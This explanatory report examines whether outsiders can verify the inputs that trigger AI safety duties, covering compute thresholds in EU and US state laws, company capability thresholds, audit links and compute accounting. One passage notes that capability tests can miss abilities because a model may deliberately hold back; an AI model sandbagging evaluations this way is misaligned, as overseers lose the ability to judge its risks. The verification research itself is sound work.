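# How far outsiders can check the quantities that trigger AI safety measures

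## What sets off an AI safety rule

Governments and AI companies have written rules to limit the harm that the most capable AI models might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Most of these rules are *triggers*, which don't affect ordinary models and apply only once a condition is met. For example, the developer may have used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, or tests may have shown that the model could do something dangerous. The developer must then do something it could otherwise have skipped, such as publish a safety plan, tighten security or delay release.

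Companies wrote the first of these safety rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have put triggers into law.

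### Input, threshold, duty

Every trigger has three parts. The *input* is a quantity or finding that somebody has to establish. The *threshold* is the value of the input at which the rule starts to apply, and the *duty* is what the developer must then do.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, bases a reporting duty on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), each a single step such as a multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that shape how the model behaves. The developer must publish a short report on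 the model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them, no later than its release.

If the developer and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, the developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold depends on what the model can do. The definition includes a developer that has started a training run and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so a company can come under the law before it has used that much.

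Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, contains a very different kind of trigger, which depends on two judgments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may remove sensitive passages from the public version. If a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", Anthropic must send a nearly complete text to at least one outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's own threshold for automating AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if the cuts stop an outside reader from judging its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps to choose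 the board) decides whether they do.

Someone who doubts that SB 53 covers a model can dispute a calculation, but whether the review rule covers it depends on Anthropic's opinion of its own model.

### The triggers in use

The table lists the main legal triggers and some of those in company policies. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it uses the policy versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Rule and date of text | Input and threshold | Duty |
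|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024; duties from August 2025) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; for the heavier duties, also revenue above $500 million | Report on each new model; public risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026; in force January 2027) | The same two lines as California | As California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
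| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (July 2026; framework duty from January 2028) | The same two lines as California | As California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026): weapons | Model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security |
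| The same policy: AI research | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
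| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | Model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with such weapons to add expected harm at severe scale | Security and release safeguards |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy (2024) | Score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems | Full programme of dangerous-capability tests before much further development |
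| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Dishonest answers in half or more of the cases on MASK, a public honesty test | No release until the rate is lower |

The European threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a tenth of the American ones. A model that passes it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

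New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California because they followed its law. The first version of New York's law, from December 2025, covered developers based on how much their compute cost. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace that test with the revenue threshold. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that it closely matched California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definitions almost word for word.

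All three state laws use exact compute and revenue figures to determine which companies must write a framework. In that framework, each company describes its own thresholds for deciding when a model has dangerous capabilities, and those thresholds determine when safeguards apply. They are more closely related to the danger than the compute and revenue figures are. Leaving them to the companies was deliberate. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the Californian approach lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and has government bodies verify their claims. The company's thresholds then acquire legal force. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails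 to comply with its own framework. The audits in Illinois also test companies against standards that the companies wrote, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Show Your Work* (2026).

### How the companies word their thresholds

Most of the inner triggers contain no number. OpenAI's depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's on whether it gives "significant" help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a passage in which Microsoft explains that it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. Anthropic gives a similar reason, that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

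Even where Anthropic sets a numerical threshold, applying it takes a lot of judgement. Its threshold for AI research has two alternative tests. The first is whether models could stand in for the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The second is whether the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, meaning two ordinary years' progress in one. If compute grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the gains multiply to give 3 × 3 = 9-fold effective growth. A year at double the rate would therefore bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. The company must compare the pace with the hypothetical rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before such help mattered. It must then find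 it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, explains much of the difference.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner reads the two statements as compatible, and they are, since the policy allows for progress that the company only expects. But the rule on outside review depends on whether a particular report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Taken literally, the rule may not apply to a finding about future models, even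 though the policy lists outside review among the company's plans at this threshold.

Anthropic's obligations have also weakened. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Crossing the same threshold would therefore have required different actions from the company in 2025 and in 2026.

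The thresholds also change. In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two, setting the lower one at full automation of entry-level research work. The July 2026 version of its policy does not include that lower threshold. The policy had five versions between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons.

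That turnover matters for the two companies that tied triggers to test scores. METR singled out Magic, a small developer of coding models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks when most others did not. Both policies were on METR's list in December 2025. It is much less certain whether the 50% line and the honesty line still bind anyone at the end of 2026, and citing either as a current rule without checking the company's latest text would be unwise.

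### Five kinds of input

These rules use four kinds of input, and policymakers could add a fifth, pretraining loss. Compute and money measure the resources behind a model or the size of its developer, and all the legal thresholds in the table use them. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, or in xAI's case the share on which it misbehaves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. An uplift result is the difference between how well people do a task with the model and without it, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's weapons thresholds call for this comparison. Expert judgement covers conclusions that people reach by weighing mixed evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

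The kinds of trigger overlap in practice. A company may run benchmarks and an uplift trial, then give the results to a committee whose opinion decides whether the threshold has been met. Most company thresholds work this way, whatever measurements the committee uses.

The developer supplies the input in nearly every case. It adds up its own training compute and reports its own revenue. It usually also chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the scores, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. Anthropic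 writes in the same policy that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the one that rests on 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the factors the department must consider include how early a developer can know that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. The verification factor applies only to the outer trigger, and the law prescribes no method. This leaves open what someone outside the company could confirm if a developer reported that its model had used 9 × 10^25 operations, or that the model gave novices no meaningful help with a weapon.

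## What it means for outsiders to be able to check a trigger input

Outsiders' ability to verify whether a model meets a threshold, as California's law calls for, depends on who they are and what the company lets them see. A government inspector with the developer's training logs might confirm within a week that a model used 9 × 10^25 operations, but a journalist with only the company's website could not.

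*Checkability* is how far someone other than the developer can confirm a trigger input. It depends on who is checking, what access they have, how much they can spend, how soon they need the answer and how hard the developer is trying to deceive them. It is a matter of degree, since a check can increase confidence without producing certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules.

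Nuclear inspection shows how much outside checks depend on access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under an old form of agreement for states with very little nuclear material, these states need not give inspectors an initial report on all of it. The IAEA warns that this significantly affects its ability to reach a sound yearly conclusion about them.

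*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for most of the methods it studied, catching a violation ten times sooner costs about ten times as much because the inspector has to repeat the check more often. Speed matters for AI triggers because many duties fall due when a company releases a model. If a check takes a year, people may have used the model for a year before anyone knows whether the rule applied.

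A check that catches an honest mistake may fail against a deliberate lie. Baker and colleagues rated methods by their chance of quickly catching a highly motivated major government, one of the hardest standards there is. Practice was far from that standard in 2024, when Scher and Thiergart found that outside evaluations of AI models relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits partly by how much deception they could withstand.

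### Measurable, reproducible, relevant

A quantity can be measurable without being checkable by outsiders. For example, a company's software may measure training compute by counting every operation in a training run, while nobody outside the company sees the count.

*Reproducibility* means that repeating a procedure gives the same number. A developer could rerun a secret test a hundred times and score 31% each time without giving outsiders any way to check the score. Outsiders can also sometimes check a process that nobody can reproduce. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that chips schedule their work and round their sums slightly differently on every training run, so repeating the procedure on the same machines produces a different model. Nobody can therefore check a model by retraining it and comparing the files. But a regulator might still confirm how much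 compute the run used by measuring the data centre's power use and rerunning short stretches of the training. Baker and colleagues consider this plausible, though it has unsolved technical problems.

*Relevance* is how closely the input tracks the danger. Baker and colleagues distinguish it from verification because even if an inspector could prove that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark, someone would still have to determine whether that made the model safe.

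### Knowing something and proving it

An outsider may know that a model has crossed a threshold and still be unable to prove it. Economists who study contracts call such a fact *observable* but not *verifiable*. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, model two firms whose managers sign a contract and then each invest in the relationship, for example by putting effort into setting up a well-run firm. Each manager sees what the other has done, but neither can prove it to a third party such as a court, so the contract cannot make payment depend on it. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, believe that Grossman and Hart were the first to draw this distinction. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) describe the same difficulty in employment, where a promise of pay for performance is legally enforceable only if a court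 can verify the performance, and such measures are hard to find.

In Grossman and Hart's model, the contract can still settle who owns each firm's assets, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Company thresholds work in a similar way. No court could easily establish whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon, so it matters a lot who decides, and the companies have mostly kept that decision for themselves. Under Anthropic's rule on outside review, a court could establish whether Anthropic had concluded that a model was highly capable, but it would have much more trouble establishing whether that conclusion was right.

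Evaluators who work inside a developer may watch a model pass a test for a dangerous capability, and the company's staff may agree with them about what happened. But if the logs are confidential, the evaluators cannot show anyone else what happened, so the public cannot verify it.

Parties who agree on the right procedure beforehand can make an outcome depend on a fact that outsiders can't verify. Rubinstein and Wolinsky discuss a seller who must spend 1.2 to make an item before anyone knows whether it will be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer, with equal chances. At a fixed price of 1.4, a buyer who values the item at 1 won't buy it, so the seller would receive only 0.7 on average and doesn't make it. Charging 0.9 when the item is worth 1 and 1.7 when it is worth 2 would bring in 1.3 on average, which is enough, but a court can't tell which price should apply. Their solution is a fixed sequence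 of announcements and challenges, in which a party gains by challenging a false statement but risks losing the sale by challenging a true one. The court can enforce these steps without knowing what the item is worth.

This method depends on two parties who both know the truth and want different things. A regulator usually doesn't know what the developer knows, so the method doesn't directly apply to them, but it might suit evaluators inside a company. A rule could let those evaluators demand a second, independent test, with a penalty if the demand proved groundless. A court would then only have to establish that they had demanded the test.

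### Four links in "not crossed"

Suppose a rule applies to models that score above 50% on a programming test, as Magic's rule did, and a developer reports that its new model scored 31%. The developer may have tested a different version from the one it released, run the test wrongly, misreported the result, or left out another run in which the model scored 55%. Or the rule may be based on the best score the model can reach with tools and plenty of time, when the developer tested it without either.

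Anyone who wants to confirm that "this model has not crossed the threshold" therefore has to establish four things:

- *identity*: the system they checked is the one at stake;
- *correctness*: the stated procedure yields the number;
- *completeness*: the developer left out no run, model or test;
- *interpretation*: the number means "not crossed" under the written rule.

Outsiders cannot establish a model's identity from its name alone, because what runs under that name can change. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update and withdrew it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether outsiders could instead use a code that OpenAI attached to each response, which was supposed to identify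 the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they collected the codes from 69,600 responses across six model names, sending the same prompt with the same settings from the same account. The responses for each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code appeared in more than 18.8% of the responses for any name. The codes varied even for the four names that included a date and were supposed to refer to a fixed version.

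That does not show that the models themselves kept changing, because the code could also change with the hardware or serving software. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means. But an outsider who tested one of these models in March could not tell from its name and code whether the model on sale in May was the same.

Technical methods can help outsiders confirm which model a claim is about. A developer can compute a *hash* of a model file, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements tied to that string, so that people who download a model can confirm which file a claim is about. For models that stay on the company's servers, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest running them in a sealed part of the chip that signs each answer, which requires the company's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can send a model test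 questions from time to time and watch for changes in its answers, but a company that recognised the questions could tune a new version to answer them like the old one.

The most familiar kind of check is whether a reported result is correct. An inspector can repeat some of the developer's tests, or sit with the staff while they run them. Scher and Thiergart judge that self-reported results without such a check provide "very little confidence".

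Nuclear inspectors have had far more trouble verifying completeness than correctness. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, a country already subject to its inspections. According to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline (2021), the IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. The IAEA (2013) describes this as its right and obligation, which includes checking that states have no undeclared activities as well as how they use declared material.

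Even a permanent inspectorate with unusually good access can verify what a state has declared and still be unable to say for years whether the declaration is complete. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both the standard inspection agreement and a further protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only of the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any more. The numbers for 2025 were 75 and 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

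Baker and colleagues point out that the chips for large-scale AI take up a lot of space and have few other uses, which makes an undeclared training run easier to find. Tests are harder to inspect because they leave much less evidence. A company could run one in an afternoon and delete the result if it disliked it.

Interpretation can fail even when everyone accepts the number. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Both figures are correct, but the first is exactly at the European threshold and the second is well over it, so the rule has to specify which count it means. Anthropic's two statements of November 2026, one about the company and one about its newest model, raised the same kind of problem without any number. These questions concern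 what a rule's words mean, while relevance concerns whether the rule was a good one.

A developer that wants to hide a crossing will attack the weakest link. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at the link where detection is least likely. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Their checks would catch a swapped model 95% of the time, a false score 90% of the time and an omitted test 40% of the time, and never raise a false alarm. If the developer is cheating, it will omit the test, and it has a 60% chance of getting away with it. After a clean inspection, the chance that the model has crossed is

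(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

The checks have lowered the outsider's estimate from 30% to 20%. Raising the 40% to 90% would lower it to about 4%, while perfecting the other two checks would leave it at 20%. If a developer makes honest mistakes, however, they could occur at any link, so better checks anywhere would help.

### Why "crossed" is easier to show than "not crossed"

Many thresholds concern what a model *can* do. A model has crossed such a threshold if at least one way of prompting and equipping it produces the dangerous performance. One successful test is therefore enough to show that the model has crossed it, provided that the test was sound and used the right model. Even a thousand failed tests leave open the possibility that better tools or a cleverer prompt would have succeeded. Scher and Thiergart list several reasons why tests miss abilities: evaluators may lack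 time or access, nobody may have discovered the best technique yet, and the developer or the model itself may be holding back on purpose. They think it may be impossible to prove that testers have got the best out of a sufficiently advanced system.

Compute thresholds have the same asymmetry, but here it arises because operations add up. If an inspector confirms that training runs for one model used a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that model is over California's threshold, whatever else the company did. To show that a model is under the threshold, an inspector has to account for all the computation that might have gone into it.

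One way to check that no model crossed a compute threshold is to start from the total number of operations a company's chips could have performed. Suppose that total was at most 3 × 10^26 over a year, and inspectors confirm that 2.5 × 10^26 went to work other than training, such as answering customers. That leaves at most 5 × 10^25 for training, so no model trained on those chips that year can have crossed California's threshold, although one could have crossed the European threshold. This assumes that the company has no other chips, owned or rented. Estimation errors also matter more as capacity grows. If the company's capacity were 3 × 10^27 operations, a 5% error in estimating it would be 1.5 × 10^26, which is more than California's threshold.

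Baker and colleagues find the same pattern in rules generally. An inspector only has to confirm the required work to verify that a company has done it, but to verify that the company has done nothing the rule forbids, the inspector also has to rule out undeclared work, at least of the kind the rule covers.

For some triggers, a single instance isn't enough to show that the threshold has been crossed. xAI's limit on dishonest answers was a share of a fixed set of questions, so an outsider would need most of the results to show whether the model had exceeded it. A trial of how much a model helps people compares averages, and one novice who succeeds with the model's help might have succeeded without it. A single instance also can't settle Anthropic's test of whether the pace of AI progress has doubled.

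Where outsiders find it harder to confirm that a trigger has not been crossed than that it has, the difference tends to favour the developer. Most triggers add duties, so a developer usually has reason to deny crossing one. An admission of crossing needs less checking because it usually brings new duties, though a company may also make one to impress investors.

### Three test cases

A developer might truthfully report 9 × 10^25 operations and give outsiders no access to its records. The number is measurable and true, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. To them, the report looks the same as one from a developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations and lied. An honest company close to a threshold can therefore benefit from inspection, because its report alone can't distinguish it from a dishonest one.

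The hash of a published model file is easy for outsiders to check but would make a poor trigger. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash in minutes, at almost no cost, and even a determined deceiver could not easily produce a different file with the same hash. But as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out, a hash authenticates the file without revealing anything about how the developer made it. It also doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. If a law required safety tests for every model whose hash ended in an even digit, outsiders could check the trigger almost perfectly, but it would be useless because the digit has no connection to the model's risks. Hashes are still valuable for identifying which model a more relevant finding is about.

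The hardest case is a number that only a regulator can confirm. Suppose a government inspector examines a developer's confidential records, finds that a model is below the threshold and publishes only that finding. Although the regulator can check the input, the public has only the regulator's word, which may be good evidence but doesn't let people check the input themselves.

Brundage and colleagues note that in many industries independent auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders trust. They argue that publication alone could not replace such audits in AI, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. The public can reasonably rely on a regulator too, but only if it is independent of the developer and has enough access to test all four links. The regulator must also state what it examined and when, because changes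 to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

The regulator must also be willing to report that it could not reach a conclusion. An announcement of "not crossed" is worth nothing if the regulator would have made it whatever it found. The IAEA has a fairly good record here. It restricted distribution of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), but acknowledged in the summary that it could no longer conclude that all nuclear material in one unnamed state was in peaceful use. For 2025, according to the European Union, the agency could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. It also withheld its broader conclusion for Ukraine, where the war kept it from verifying some material, while reporting no sign of a proliferation concern. An AI regulator would need a similar third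 verdict between "crossed" and "not crossed". Otherwise, whenever the records were incomplete, it would have to either accuse the developer or clear it.

The IAEA also sends its detailed reports to a board that includes rival governments, which have the motive and the means to dispute a false finding. An AI regulator that reported only to its own minister would not face that scrutiny, so the public would have less reason to believe it.

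Hardware might eventually reduce the need for trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices attached to AI chips that could prove that an evaluation ran on the relevant model, while hiding the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Experts disagree about whether such devices could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even a perfect device would prove only which model was tested and that the evaluation ran correctly. Someone would still have to look for tests that never ran on the device and decide what the result meant under the rule.

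## Training compute and company spending

Developers usually calculate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from which chips they used and for how long, instead of counting individual operations. To check a reported figure, an outsider has to redo at least one of these calculations, and preferably both.

### Two ways to count

A language model consists mostly of *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

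6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the calculation includes only the active parameters.

The calculation from hardware is

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

*Utilisation* is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip on 16-bit numbers), run for 60 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

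Outsiders can look up a chip's peak speed, but they usually have to guess the utilisation. The same run would use 2.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 4.1 × 10^25 at 50%. The difference has no legal effect for this run, because all three results lie between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. But if the chips ran for 180 days, the results would be 7.4 × 10^25 at 30%, 9.9 × 10^25 at 40% and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50%. Whether California's law covered the model would then depend on the utilisation, which only the developer's engineers would know.

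Estimates of training compute also depend on the number format the developer used. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who doesn't know the format can be wrong by a factor of two, on top of any error in estimating utilisation.

An auditor who can do both calculations should compare the results. Suppose a developer declares 400 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which imply about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, but its chip records add up to 5 × 10^25. The auditor can then ask about the other 1.6 × 10^25, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a run that crashed and had to restart.

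The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both calculations. A developer may use any method as long as it judges its estimate accurate to within 30%. This margin is fairly generous, since a developer that assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is 30% or 50% is off by only 25% of its estimate. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A reported figure rules out a crossing only if it is below about 7.7 × 10^24 and the developer judged its own accuracy correctly.

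### What belongs in the count

A margin of error doesn't resolve disagreements about which computation to count. The preamble to the EU AI Act covers all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of *synthetic data* (training text written by another model). California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could reach two different totals for one model and defend both.

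The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much can depend on the choice.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Training runs that the developer abandoned | 1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

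The model crosses California's threshold only if the abandoned training runs count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that they should, because developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the discarded versions helped to produce the model on sale. The paper proposes counting everything the developer spent on the project, including the training of any "teacher" model whose answers the final model learned from. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from.

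The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended in 2024 that developers leave out abandoned branches and repeated calculations when counting training compute. Casper and colleagues think this would let companies move much of their work into exempt categories, and the DeepSeek case supports their view. Their own rule would still exempt the compute behind models and data that others give away, partly because nobody may know how much was used. A company could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-finished model for free, resuming training and counting only the compute used after the release, so they suggest that regulators count the compute behind anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, if the developer can justify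 the exemption to an auditor. They acknowledge that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later contributes to a model.

Chips can repeat calculations to save memory, which increases the total. If they redo the whole first pass through the model, each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six, and the total in the example rises from 3.4 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25. An estimate based on parameters misses this extra work. An estimate based on chips includes it if the utilisation figure covers everything the chips did, but many engineers quote a figure that excludes repeated work.

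The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this stage the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes about six. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on half of them, generation would take 8 × 10^24 operations and training 1.2 × 10^25. The total, 2 × 10^25 operations, is well over half of what pretraining took.

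When a model writes attempts or synthetic data for training, its chips do much the same work as when it answers customers. An inspector who looks only at power use or chip activity may be unable to tell these apart, and has to find out whether the text was later used for training. This makes it less reliable to estimate training compute by subtracting other work from a company's total capacity, because some of the work that looks like answering customers may have been training.

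### Checks that need the company's records

If a developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, the simplest records to use are the provider's bills and its allocation logs, which show how many chips the developer had and when. The run of 16,000 chips for 60 days would appear as about 23 million chip-hours. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips could have performed at most 8.2 × 10^25 operations. An auditor who knows the number format could therefore tell from the logs alone that the run stayed below California's threshold, whatever the utilisation. The run also very likely passed the European threshold, since utilisation of just over 12% would have been enough.

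Regulators could start using such logs soon. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods that the United States could put in place within about a year to find out whether buyers misuse its chips. Their list includes audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and class them as novel, meaning that export control enforcers don't use them yet but could with existing technology.

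Each cloud provider's records cover only the computing done on its own machines. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, no single provider's records would show that the threshold had been crossed, though the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. An auditor therefore has to start from the developer, list every provider it paid, and obtain the logs from each. Payment records help because a company that hides a provider also has to hide the money it paid. However, a partner may supply chips without charging for them, which is one reason Casper and colleagues treat formally cooperating companies as a single developer.

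A company that owns its data centres gets no bill for chip-hours, so an auditor has to start with the chips. Inspectors choose a random sample from the list of serial numbers and look for those chips in the building. The sample can be small. If 5% of the listed chips are missing or fake, checking 60 will reveal at least one of these 95% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspection established and highly effective, but expensive and intrusive.

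Inspectors can still be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replica servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while the real ones were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs and check the identity of the people showing them round.

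Checking a sample of listed chips can show whether any have left the building, which is export inspectors' main worry, but it can't reveal chips that were never listed, which are the greater worry for a compute trigger. Sales records from chip makers would help, but the American export agency's records show how many chips went to a buyer over time, not what is at a site today. Only certain approved foreign data centres have to keep inventories and report on them twice a year. A developer could also rent plenty of computing power elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

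*Compute accounting* combines these records. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period to find the available chip-hours, then checks that the company's logs account for all of them, including idle time. Any gap needs an explanation, as it would in a financial audit. Casper and colleagues want developers to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report, so that an auditor can dispute one item without rejecting the whole report. Companies could do this now with the software that schedules work on their chips. There is no standard yet for how large a gap an auditor should tolerate.

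The logs may be complete but false; a company might, for example, label a training run as customer service. An inspector can test the labels by re-running part of the work. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them, and gives the inspector a hash of each copy so that later changes can be detected. The inspector picks some intervals at random and repeats them on trusted machines. Each repeat should produce a model very close, though not identical, to the next saved copy. If a developer had invented 10% of the intervals, re-running 20 intervals would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one invented interval, using a small fraction of the original run's compute.

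This method would show that the declared work took place and used roughly the compute the developer claimed, but not that the developer trained nothing else. It also requires inspectors to handle the model and its data, which are among the company's most valuable secrets, and somebody has to decide how much two runs can differ before the difference is suspicious. Inspectors could try the method today on a willing developer, but they could not yet rely on it against one trying hard to deceive them.

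Chips could also sign their own records. Some AI chips already contain a secret key that proves their identity. Avellar and Grunewald propose using this key to check where a chip is. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Because signals travel at a limited speed, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. They rate this method as highly effective and cheap, though it does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship.

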